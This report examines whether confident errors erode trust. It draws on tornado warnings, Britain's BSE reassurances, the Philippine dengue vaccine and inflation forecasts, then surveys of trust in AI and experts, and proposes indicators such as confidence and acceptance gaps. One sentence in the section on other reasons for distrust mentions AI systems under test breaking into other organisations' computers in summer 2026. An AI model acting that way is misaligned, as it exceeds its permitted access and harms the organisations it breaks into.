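About three-quarters of US National Weather Service tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado is confirmed in the area and period the warning covers. Warnings are issued so that people take cover, but someone who takes one to mean that a tornado is definitely coming will usually find it wrong. If repeated errors reduce trust, we would expect people in places with many false alarms to be slower to take shelter.

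Simmons and Sutter (2009) found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, after allowing for other factors. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect may be reversible, since they estimate that a fall in the national ratio over those years reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

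Casualties are only indirect evidence about trust. Black and Ashley note in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings* (2011) that Simmons and Sutter acknowledged having no direct evidence that false alarms make warnings less credible. Black and Ashley found that a warning was in force for about three-quarters of the 1,136 tornado deaths between 1986 and 2007. Some of those victims may have ignored the warning, but others were probably asleep and never heard it.

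Geography could also produce part of the pattern. In the mid-South, many tornadoes strike at night, and forests and hills hide them. If nobody sees a tornado, a correct warning can be recorded as a false alarm. Darkness also makes tornadoes more dangerous, so an area could have more recorded false alarms and more deaths even if nobody had lost trust in the warnings.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) measured trust directly in a large regional survey. People who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. The study also compared the answers with the service's archives and found that opinions of its accuracy partly reflected what had happened locally. This is the most direct evidence that errors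 reduce trust and that lower trust changes behaviour. But a single survey can't show whether the distrust or the belief that warnings were inaccurate came first, and people who already distrust the service may remember its false alarms better.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that most people had not noticed how often tornado warnings were false. In 2016 they surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, who estimated on average that 39% of the warnings in their area were false alarms. The actual average for their counties over the previous five years was about 87%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been a false alarm. When asked separately how accurate the alerts were, respondents answered about 65% on average. The two answers were almost uncorrelated, so people may think of false alarms and accuracy as separate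 matters.

Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether residents had taken protective action. Residents who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, but so were those who thought the alerts were accurate. This may be because both groups paid more attention to warnings than other people did.

People may also be more forgiving than forecasters expect. After a false alarm, participants in a study by Lim and colleagues mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, although 44% said they would be more critical of them. Some people don't count a tornado that changes direction as a false alarm.

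These results don't rule out a cry-wolf effect. Almost all the counties had high false-alarm ratios, so there was little variation to compare, and people may misreport what they did. Lim and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 804 people in which residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not match the actual ratio. False alarms may therefore change what people do without changing what they say about the forecasters. They seem likely to have a modest effect on behaviour, but nothing in this record resembles a collapse in trust.

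### Adding a probability to the warning

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that varied false alarms and certainty separately. Students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, while leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid recommended salting when the chance of freezing was above a threshold, which differed between groups. Some participants saw only the recommendation and a temperature forecast, while others also saw the probability of freezing. The experiment had 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

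The table covers 60 nights, 18 of them freezing. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Aid recommended salting at | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance or more | 38 of 56 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% chance or more | 29 of 45 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% chance or more | 18 of 30 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% chance or more | 8 of 15 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

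Participants trusted the aid somewhat more when it gave fewer false alarms. But raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to their trust, their decisions or how often they followed the advice. Showing them the probability of a freeze improved all three across the groups as a whole. It also caused no additional missed freezes, whereas a higher threshold reduces false alarms but leads to more missed freezes.

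*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a game in which forecasters sometimes gave false alarms. Flat recommendations were less effective than probabilities because their false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. The two experiments are stronger evidence than the casualty figures for the claim that overconfidence itself does some harm, because participants faced the same outcomes whether or not they saw a probability.

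### Assurances that British beef was safe

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s. Officials at first expected it to behave like scrapie, a sheep disease that does not infect people. The Independent's *How one cow's death led to an epidemic* reports that in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed his young daughter a beefburger at an agricultural fair. The chief medical officer declared beef safe the same year, and his successor, Kenneth Calman, repeated the claim in 1993. The BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports that the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk from beef" and later called the statement a mistake.

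On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. When the official BSE Inquiry (2000) signed its report, more than 80 people had died of the human form of the disease or were thought to be dying of it, most of them young.

Calman told the inquiry that by "safe" he had meant that the risk was negligible, not zero. He compared this to calling a driver safe, which doesn't mean that the driver will never have an accident (Farmers Weekly, *Safe beef `did not mean zero risk*, 1998). Listeners who took "safe" to mean "no risk" heard more confidence than he says he intended. He could have avoided this by saying at the time that he meant negligible risk.

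The inquiry, chaired by Lord Phillips, also concluded that the government had not lied, according to the agriculture minister's *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report* (Brown, 2000). The government had believed the risk to humans was remote and had wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. But its campaign of reassurance was a mistake, and the public felt betrayed when the announcement came.

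On that verdict, the assurances were confident errors rather than deceit, but some evidence is less favourable to the government. According to the BSE Inquiry, officials did not conceal the growing knowledge about BSE, but they never told the public that transmission to humans now seemed more likely. The Independent's *Public misled over BSE* reports that Phillips did find concealment in the first six months. The Telegraph reported that Brian Dickinson, an agriculture ministry official, admitted the ministry tended to sound more reassuring than it ideally should have. Officials could therefore have misled the public about how sure they were even if they sincerely believed that beef was safe.

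In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001), an MP said he did not know whether the government's misleading answers had been intentional, but that farmers and victims' families felt bitterly betrayed by the failure to apologise or explain. People can evidently see a confident error as a breach of integrity, particularly when the source is slow to account for it.

### How far trust in food and government recovered

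The best-timed measurement came from a small survey of meat consumers in central Scotland that was already under way when the news broke. Smith reports in *How now, mad‐cow?* that researchers questioned 50 of them again within three days of the announcement and found that they trusted information sources less. The result shows an immediate reaction, but not which part of the news caused it or how long it lasted.

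Beef eating recovered faster than opinions of the government. In a pilot study summarised in Faunalytics' *Influences On Behaviour Towards Food-Related Health Risks*, over a third of respondents had temporarily stopped eating British beef, but the main lasting effect was on attitudes to food safety, regulation and official information. In 1996 the agriculture minister, Douglas Hogg, predicted a permanent decline in beef eating, according to The Independent's *Beef sales 'never likely to make full recovery'*. NZ Skeptics' *Mad Consumer Disease* (2004) reports that sales later rose above their pre-crisis level, though the Faunalytics summary is less clear about how fully they recovered.

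In a poll for the Cabinet Office in early 1999, most people did not trust the government to tell the truth about food safety, yet 86% had confidence in the food they ate (*Government not trusted on food safety*, Farmers Weekly, 1999). Respondents trusted scientists more than ministers. Their distrust also covered genetically modified food, which might mean that it had spread from beef. But without a comparable poll from before 1996, nobody can tell how much of the distrust BSE caused.

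*Recuperating from BSE* (Wales, Harvey and Warde, 2006) describes how the BSE crisis quickly became a crisis of trust in government and science. By the mid-2000s, however, Britain had the highest reported trust in food safety of the countries the paper compared. The paper attributes this partly to changes by retailers and a major government reform that created the Food Standards Agency. Trust in food therefore recovered within about ten years, partly because a new institution took over from the one that had failed, but this does not show that people forgave the ministers or believed their successors.

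Overconfidence was only one of several possible causes of the distrust. People had died, and many others wondered whether they would be next. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* notes that the government was also trying to protect beef exports. Every reassurance served that purpose, so listeners would have had good reason to suspect bias.

One small piece of evidence suggests that a failed claim can itself damage trust. *BSE eroded faith in MPs*, in Times Higher Education, describes a survey that asked students what makes a source of information trustworthy. Knowledge, responsibility and a lack of vested interests all mattered, but having been right in the past mattered most. The students gave their own opinions of what affects their trust, which may not match how they react to real sources.

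### A dengue vaccine in the Philippines

In April 2016 the Philippine government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first licensed vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne disease. More than 800,000 children received at least one dose. On 29 November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could lead to more severe illness in people who had never had dengue before vaccination. The government suspended the programme within days.

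The risk was concentrated in the minority of recipients who had not had dengue before. The World Health Organization estimated that over five years the vaccine caused about 5 extra hospital admissions per 1,000 of these recipients and prevented about 15 per 1,000 among those who had already had dengue. If 700 of every 1,000 recipients had already had dengue, the vaccine would prevent about 10.5 admissions and cause 1.5. A programme can therefore reduce illness overall and still harm children whose parents had heard that the vaccine was safe.

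In *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (2019), Heidi Larson and two colleagues compared surveys about vaccines in general from 2015, before the scare, and 2018, after it.

| Share who strongly agreed that vaccines are | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 93% | 32% |
| Safe | 82% | 21% |
| Effective | 82% | 22% |

Of the four records, this one shows most clearly that distrust spread beyond the product at fault. The figures probably overstate how many people turned against vaccines, because they count only strong agreement and some people may have moved to a milder "agree". In 2019 the country had a measles epidemic with more than 40,000 reported cases and over 500 deaths. Falling confidence may have contributed, but measles vaccination had been declining for several years before the Dengvaxia announcement.

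Politics made the scare worse. The programme had started weeks before a presidential election, and the next administration investigated the officials responsible. Public lawyers blamed the vaccine for individual children's deaths, often against medical experts' judgement, and televised hearings kept the accusations in the news. Parents were reacting to allegations of vaccine deaths and corruption as well as to an overconfident claim about safety. We can't separate the effects of these causes using surveys taken three years apart.

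Vaccination later recovered, at least in part. By late 2022 more than 70 million Filipinos, about two-thirds of the population, had completed a course of COVID-19 vaccine. Some did so under pressure, because the authorities had restricted unvaccinated people's movements, including on public transport in Manila. High uptake under such rules is evidence of reliance, but much weaker evidence that people again believed officials about safety.

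### Inflation that was supposed to be transitory

During 2021 the US Federal Reserve repeatedly called rising inflation "transitory", and its chair, Jerome Powell, dropped the word only at the end of November. US inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022. In August 2021 the Bank of England predicted that UK inflation would peak at about 4% and then fall back, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022.

Confidence fell in both countries. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in Powell on the economy dropped from 55% in 2021 to 36% in 2023, while the share for President Biden fell from 57% to 35%. The similar declines suggest that much of Powell's loss came from general anger about prices and the government rather than from memory of his forecasts.

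The Bank of England surveys households on whether they are satisfied with how it sets interest rates to control inflation. Dissatisfied people outnumbered satisfied ones for the first time in 2022, and net satisfaction reached a low of −21 points in August 2023. By then inflation had fallen well below its peak, but the Bank had raised its interest rate to 5.25%, the highest in 15 years. The timing is at least as consistent with anger about mortgage costs as with a delayed judgement on the 2021 forecast. Net satisfaction improved over the following year.

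Inflation expectations changed less than satisfaction did. In the University of Michigan's surveys, Americans still expected long-run inflation of about 3% a year. They may still have relied on the Federal Reserve to bring inflation under control, whatever they told pollsters about its chair. Their expectations could also reflect decades of low inflation and have little to do with the central bank.

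Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. He found that its accuracy had worsened significantly, but that other central banks had made similar errors during unusual shocks, such as the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Throughout, the Bank had published its uncertainty in *fan charts*, which show a widening band of possible outcomes around the central forecast. Bernanke recommended replacing the charts with alternative scenarios because they conveyed little useful information to the public. A source can therefore publish its uncertainty and still sound overconfident to people who hear only the headline forecast.

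### The cases nobody records

Researchers seldom choose such cases at random. A false reassurance usually leads to an inquiry or a special survey only if people are harmed and complain. If BSE had proved harmless to people, as scrapie appears to be, the same claims about beef would have been just as overconfident given what officials knew in 1990, but there would have been no deaths to investigate and no reason to ask whether the public felt betrayed.

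Confident errors can look far more damaging than they usually are if researchers mainly study the ones that reduced trust. Suppose officials make 40 confident claims that prove wrong, and the public hears about 10 of them. Trust falls sharply in 4 of those 10 cases. Researchers study all 4, but only 1 of the 6 in which little happened. Trust then falls sharply in 80% of the published cases, compared with 40% of the errors the public heard about and 10% of all the errors.

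If beef sales did recover fully, Hogg's public prediction about them was wrong, on a subject where the government had already lost much of its credibility. There seems to be no survey of whether that particular mistake made anyone trust the minister less.

Regular measurement reduces this selection problem. The tornado studies include ordinary false alarms that harmed nobody, and the Bank of England's survey runs every quarter whether or not the Bank's forecasts have failed. Both show weaker or less clearly attributable losses of trust than the beef and vaccine cases, which is what selection would produce. But those cases also involved more frightening harm and stronger suspicions of concealment, so selection may not be the whole explanation.

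Case histories can still test claims that something never happens. The Philippine surveys are hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust always stays with the product at fault, and Britain's later confidence in its food shows that a severe scare need not leave people permanently distrustful. To learn how often confident errors cause distrust that spreads or lasts, researchers would have to choose the claims before anyone knew how they would turn out. They could list every public assurance a health agency made in a year, record how certain each one sounded, and track trust in the agency whether or not the assurances held up.

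## What surveys show about trust in AI and in experts

Surveys give little sign that the general public is losing trust in AI's answers. In the United States, that trust stayed low between 2025 and 2026 while use grew quickly. Internationally, people who use AI trust it much more than those who don't. But trust fell sharply in 2025 among software developers, who can test the answers they get. Americans' confidence in scientists fell after 2020, mainly among Republicans. None of these surveys measured how confident the sources sounded, so they are poor evidence of whether overconfidence caused the changes.

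### More use and the same low trust

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected American adults, which repeated questions from April 2025. Interviewers asked how much of the time people thought they could "trust the information generated by AI", and offered four answers: hardly ever, only some of the time, most of the time and almost all of the time. The table uses the trend figures that Quinnipiac University (2026) published with the poll.

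| Share of American adults who | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can trust AI information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
| Can hardly ever trust it | 24% | 27% |
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily life | 44% | 55% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Think the people leading AI development don't represent their interests | 37% | 47% |

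Use of AI for research rose by 14 points. Both changes in trust are small enough to be due to chance, but with a margin of error of 3.3 points, the polls also can't rule out a small real fall.

Low trust in AI may be justified. When the first poll came out, Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, found the answers reassuring and called them healthy scepticism (Quinnipiac University, 2025). The answer options are too vague to show whether he was right. The 11 language models in the calibration tests averaged 79% accuracy, which many people would call "most of the time", but accuracy varied with the task, and nobody knows how accurate AI was on the questions these respondents had asked it. The perception gap could therefore be positive or negative.

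The level of trust a poll finds depends on the question. In an Economist/YouGov poll five weeks earlier, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount and 58% trusted it not much or not at all. The later figure of 21% does not show that trust fell, because YouGov asked about AI in general and the later question was about how often AI's information can be trusted. Only repeating the same question can show a trend, and few surveys have done so for long. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), for example, followed AI use through three rounds in 2025 but measured trust in AI's information only in the last.

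Quinnipiac also asked people to imagine an AI tool that had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. O'Neill took this as a sign of distrust, and it looks like the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found. But the question didn't say that adding a human would make the reading worse, so respondents could reasonably have expected the two together to catch more mistakes than either alone.

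### Users and non-users

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, runs two surveys that cover more countries. Its *Digital News Report*, published in June 2026, covers almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* reports that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots. The figure is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't.

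About 10% of respondents used chatbots for news each week, so the overall trust figure mostly reflects people who had not recently used them for news. If the share of users doubled to 20%, overall trust would rise from 20% to about 22%, even if trust among users and non-users stayed the same.

The difference between users and non-users doesn't show that experience creates trust. People who already trust chatbots are more likely to try them, and people misled by a chatbot may stop using it (the hot stove effect) and so count as non-users.

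In the same chapter, 4% of respondents in the 27 markets where the institute asked the question said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. This much-quoted figure is a share of all respondents, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. The share among users is around 44%, though rounding alone would allow anything from 37% to 53%. People may also overstate how often they click through. Chatbot users who did click through were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say that they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source.

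The Reuters Institute's second survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), deals specifically with AI and appeared at the end of October. The polling company YouGov questioned 18,921 people in nine countries between 14 August and 28 September, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026). Six of the countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) had also taken part in 2024 and 2025.

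| Share of people in the six countries | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the last week | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Use it daily | 7% | 16% | 28% |
| Used it to get information in the last week | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Used it to get news in the last week | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Most of these users trust the answers they get. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), a summary of the results by the report's lead author, puts trust across the nine countries at 75% among people who asked AI factual questions, 76% among those who asked it for advice and 72% among those who got news from it. Few people said they distrusted the answers.

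The 72% for news is much higher than the 44% in the *Digital News Report*, although both figures describe users and come from the same year. The surveys covered different countries, and the first asked about answers people had received themselves, while the *Digital News Report* asked about news from AI chatbots in general. People may well trust the answers they remember getting more than the technology as a whole.

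Convenience was a reason for using AI for 64% of users, and the ability to converse with the system was a reason for 56%. Only 21% said they used AI because it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Users can therefore lose some trust in a chatbot and keep asking it questions because it is still the quickest way to get an answer. Rising use is thus weak evidence of rising trust, and a developer who watches only usage figures could miss a fall in trust.

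The 2025 round can't be compared directly with these levels of trust, because its questions were about particular products and AI answers in search engines. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 29% of people trusted ChatGPT, 12 points more than distrusted it. That means about 17% distrusted it and more than half did neither or had no opinion, so it would be wrong to describe everyone who didn't express trust as distrustful. Among people who had seen AI answers in search results, 50% trusted them.

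Opinions that the institute measured the same way in 2025 and 2026 barely changed. In 2025, the share of people in the six countries who expected AI to make news less trustworthy was 19 points larger than the share who expected the opposite. *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* (Santamato, 2026) reports a 17-point difference for 2026. The institute disregards changes of two points or less because YouGov draws its samples from people who have volunteered to take surveys. The samples also leave out people who are not online, who probably use AI least.

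### Developers, who find out when AI is wrong

The sharpest fall in trust appears among software developers. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, asks developers each year how much they trust the accuracy of AI tools. More than 49,000 people took part in the 2025 survey, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025).

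The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that the share of developers who trust the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive gives a fall from about 40% to about 30%, and Stack Overflow has also published a figure of 29% for 2025. These lower figures probably count only developers who "somewhat" trust AI and leave out the 3% or so who trust it highly. Both comparisons show a fall of about ten points in a year.

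The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) reports that the share of developers who distrust AI's accuracy rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while the share who trust it fell from 43% to 33%. Over the same period, the share who were using AI tools or planning to use them rose from 76% to 84%.

Reluctant newcomers can't explain the whole fall in trust from 43% to 33%. If only people who used or planned to use AI answered the question, all the newcomers distrusted it, and everyone else thought as before, trust would have fallen only to about 39%. Some of the developers who already used AI must have changed their minds, unless the two surveys reached different kinds of people.

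That is possible, because Stack Overflow doesn't draw a random sample. It recruits respondents mainly through its own channels (Waters, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026), so its most engaged users are the most likely to answer. Developers who now take all their questions to an AI assistant have less reason to visit the site, and their absence would make the remaining respondents look more sceptical. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) reports that between about 26,000 and 67,000 people have responded each year, and that Stack Overflow changed its question about AI use in 2025. The new wording affects comparisons of use more than comparisons of trust.

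If the fall is real, it fits the experiments on feedback by Jones and colleagues, in which students became wary of an unreliable assistant only if they learned the right answers. Developers often learn within minutes whether code works, because they can run it. In the 2025 survey, they complained that AI code was "almost right, but not quite", and most spent longer fixing it than they had expected. But the survey didn't record how confident the AI tools had sounded. The fall could have come from ordinary errors, or from developers giving the tools harder work.

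In October 2026 Stack Overflow reported that 6.6% of developers trusted AI for important decisions, while nearly half trusted it where they could verify the work. These questions differ too much from the earlier one to show whether trust has fallen further since 2025, but the responses do show that trust depends heavily on the task. A developer who lets an assistant write a function and tests it, but refuses to let it choose the company's database, can be trusting it appropriately in both cases.

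### What users report after a false answer

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe examined selective trust in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 users. Users who had encountered hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents fluently as fact, had become more careful in some situations than in others but did not report a general mistrust of AI. Their caution depended on the stakes, their knowledge of the subject and what they had come to expect of the system. Some also relied on a feeling that an answer was wrong.

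The institute's 2025 survey found the same habit in a much larger sample. Many respondents looked for confirmation elsewhere after reading an AI search answer, especially on health or politics. People who trusted the answers were more likely to follow the links regularly (46%, against 20% of those who distrusted them). Checking may have given them reason to trust the answers, or people who liked an answer may have wanted to read more.

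Lee and See called caution by context functional specificity. It would let people keep using AI where it is reliable without being misled where it isn't. There is less evidence that people manage it. These users were all describing their own behaviour, and they could only describe the hallucinations they had noticed. Participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A user may check every answer about medicines and still accept a false one about tax because nothing about it seemed odd. A study of users would also include few people who had given up on AI after a bad error.

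### Scientists and journalists

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked for years how much confidence people have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The share of American adults with at least a fair amount of confidence was 86% in early 2019 and 87% in April 2020, near the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It had fallen to 73% by 2023, and *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024) reports that it was 76% in October 2024. Pew's October 2025 survey found little change.

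Most of the fall was among Republicans and people who lean Republican, whose confidence dropped from 85% in April 2020 to 61% in 2023, then rose to 66% in 2024. Among Democrats, confidence stayed close to 90%. Both groups lived through the same pandemic and the same scientific mistakes, so the mistakes alone can't explain why only one group lost confidence. The pattern is closer to the model of Gentzkow and colleagues, in which people judge a source by whether it agrees with them. Errors may still have contributed. Republicans may have heard more about them, or may have minded more about the restrictions that officials had justified with confident scientific claims.

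Pew's question is also about motives more than accuracy. Someone could think epidemiologists are usually right and still doubt that they act in the public's interest. In the 2024 survey, 89% of Americans described research scientists as intelligent but only 65% as honest.

In other countries, too, people doubt scientists' integrity and openness more often than their competence. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found fairly high trust, averaging 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Overall trust in scientists was not low in any country. Worldwide, 78% of people considered scientists qualified to do important research, 57% considered them honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether trust was rising or falling.

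Trust in journalists is lower. The *Digital News Report* found that 37% of people trusted most news most of the time, which the University of Oxford notes is the lowest figure since the series began in 2015. Trust had fallen in 29 of the 48 markets.

Pew asked Americans whether scientists mean well, while Quinnipiac asked how often AI's information can be trusted, so the ratio between Pew's 76% for scientists and Quinnipiac's 21% for AI doesn't measure how much more Americans trust scientists.

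### Other reasons for distrust

Americans' opinions of AI became much worse between Quinnipiac's two polls. More people expected it to destroy jobs and to do more harm than good, but their trust in its information hardly changed. This suggests that trust in AI's answers doesn't just reflect how people feel about AI. It is also evidence against the idea that bad answers worsened people's opinions, since people did not report that the answers had become less trustworthy.

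Part of the change came from people making up their minds. The share who thought the people leading AI development represented their interests stayed at 5%, while the share who didn't know enough to judge fell from 54% to 46%. That fall was nearly as large as the growth in criticism.

Groups that worry more about AI do not always trust its answers less. Among Democrats, 49% were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans, but nearly equal shares (20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans) trusted its information most of the time or more. Trust in AI's answers has not yet split along party lines the way confidence in scientists has. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were more likely to be very concerned than those who said they knew hardly anything (50% against 31%), and also more likely to trust its information (25% against 12%).

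Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reported in August that people trust AI's makers even less than AI itself. Quinnipiac found that 76% of Americans thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. People can hold these opinions and still believe what a chatbot tells them about a recipe. But customers who already think a company is dishonest could more easily see its product's confident errors as salesmanship. An unofficial summary, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), reports that perceived dishonesty drove people's pessimism about how governments, politicians and news media would use AI. It also reports that people who better understood AI's limitations trusted it slightly less, which is consistent with a correction of excess trust.

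The AI security incidents of summer 2026, in which AI systems under test broke into other organisations' computers, are another possible cause of distrust. They can't explain the fall in trust among developers, which happened a year earlier, or the results of Quinnipiac's March poll. The Reuters Institute surveyed people in the weeks after the first incidents became public and found that AI use had grown and that most users trusted the answers, so the incidents had evidently not put most users off. They may have lowered trust by a few points, but it is impossible to tell without an identical survey from just before.

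RAND's *Trust Unpacked* (2026), a review of ways to measure trust in institutions, concludes that surveys are good at recording attitudes and long-term trends but less able to capture changes around particular events or what people do in practice. The level of trust also can't show which of an institution's qualities people were judging.

### Erosion, stable low trust or conditional trust

Stable, low trust in AI best fits the data on the American public, but the data come from two polls eleven months apart and could conceal a small decline. Suppose that in 2025, 30% of people who used AI for research trusted its information, compared with 17% of everyone else. Overall trust would have been 22%, as Quinnipiac found. Because users trust AI more, the growth in use from 37% to 51% should then have raised overall trust to about 24% by 2026. Quinnipiac found 21%, so trust may have fallen slightly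 within one or both groups. But those group figures are invented, and a three-point difference could be chance.

Trust among people who use AI regularly is better described as conditional. They rely on it for convenience, mostly believe its answers, and report more caution when the stakes are high. Surveys do show a loss of trust in AI among developers in 2025 and in scientists among Republicans after 2020. The developers' loss of trust is more likely to be an effect of errors, because developers get quick feedback and their complaint was about the quality of AI's work.

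Neither of these falls amounts to a collapse in trust. Developers kept adopting AI tools as their trust in them fell, and confidence in scientists has stopped falling and partly recovered. The public's trust in AI is low, but it was already low in the first of these surveys, so they did not record a collapse that could explain it.

All of these survey series use a new sample each time, so they can't show whether a given person trusted AI, encountered a confident error and then trusted it less. A panel study that surveyed the same people repeatedly, including those who had stopped using AI, could show this. Early warning of a collapse in trust would require such a study.

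## Indicators that would show a collapse of trust in time

Nobody has yet shown that any indicator can predict a collapse of trust in AI or in experts. The most promising approach is to compare how accurate people believe a source is with how accurate it actually is, because the two can diverge long before opinion surveys change. People's reactions to a known error come later, but they help distinguish a collapse from a justified loss of trust. AI companies hold much of the data needed for this monitoring.

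### Why average trust is a late signal

Surveys record people's reactions only to errors they know about. Most errors go undiscovered, so measured trust could stay the same for months while an assistant's accuracy falls, until a newspaper tests the assistant and the public learns about the errors all at once.

Average trust is also not enough to distinguish a collapse from a justified correction. Researchers would have to measure the source's accuracy, people's trust in other sources, and how quickly trust recovers.

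### Gaps that open before anyone notices

The earliest possible warning is a growing *confidence gap*, which is average stated confidence minus accuracy. An auditor could measure it by randomly sampling real users' questions, recording the assistant's answers and confidence, and checking the answers. With 1,000 checked answers and accuracy around 80%, chance would move the result by up to about 2.5 points either way. A rise from 5 points to 10 between two such samples would be too large for chance to explain. If an assistant gives no percentages, the auditor could ask readers how sure its wording sounds.

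The gap can also grow because people ask harder questions, even if the assistant hasn't changed. The auditor can check this by repeating a fixed set of questions alongside each new sample. If the gap grows only in the new samples, the questions have changed. Users face the same danger either way, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix it.

The *perception gap* is the accuracy people attribute to a source minus its real accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues measured it by showing people a set of answers and asking how likely each one was to be right. A large positive gap shows how far trust could fall before it became too low, but not whether or when people will discover that they overestimate the source. A widening negative gap is a more direct sign of collapse, because it means people increasingly underestimate the source.

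The gap can also turn negative because the source has improved before public opinion of it has, so anyone who publishes the gap should also publish both figures used to calculate it.

### What people accept and what they check

A healthy level of trust should lead people to accept right advice much more often than wrong advice. The difference is

acceptance gap = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

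In the image-sorting experiment by Peters and Scharlau, it was 86% − 45%, or 41 points. Srinivasan and Thomason use a stricter version that counts only cases in which the user at first disagreed with the AI. Suppose there are 100 such cases. The AI is right in 60 and the user switches to its answer in 42 of them, and it is wrong in 40 and she switches in 10. Then:

- The *switch rate* is 52 ÷ 100, or 52%.
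- *Over-reliance* is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.
- *Under-reliance* is 18 ÷ 60, or 30%.
- The acceptance gap is 70% − 25%, or 45 points.

Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice are more useful than the switch rate alone, which would fall whether people were learning to use the assistant or withdrawing from it altogether. Acceptance of wrong advice would fall in both cases, but acceptance of right advice would fall only if people were withdrawing. A shrinking gap between the two rates would be a warning, though it could also mean that the assistant's remaining errors have become harder to spot.

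These measures can't replace asking people about their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of inferring trust from users' interactions with the AI, and none could reliably identify moments of high or low trust. They then used people's own ratings, having the assistant give reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

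The *checking rate* is the share of answers that people verify, for example by opening a source or running the code. A fall in this rate is a warning if accuracy has not improved, because errors go undiscovered for longer. If the listener who keeps score checked one answer in forty instead of one in twenty, she would need a year instead of six months to discover that her source is overconfident.

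Checking can also fall for harmless reasons. People may have learned which answers they can accept without checking, or a new page design may have made the links harder to find. A high rate of checking isn't clear evidence of distrust either, since people who trusted AI search answers followed the links more often than people who distrusted them.

### How trust behaves after an error

A widely reported error allows researchers to measure four more things, provided that they were already surveying people beforehand:

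- *Depth* is trust before the error minus the lowest level afterwards.
- *Half-recovery time* is how long trust takes to regain half of that loss.
- *Spread* is the fall in trust in another source divided by the fall in trust in the source at fault.
- The *dishonesty share* is the proportion of people aware of the error who call it deliberate.

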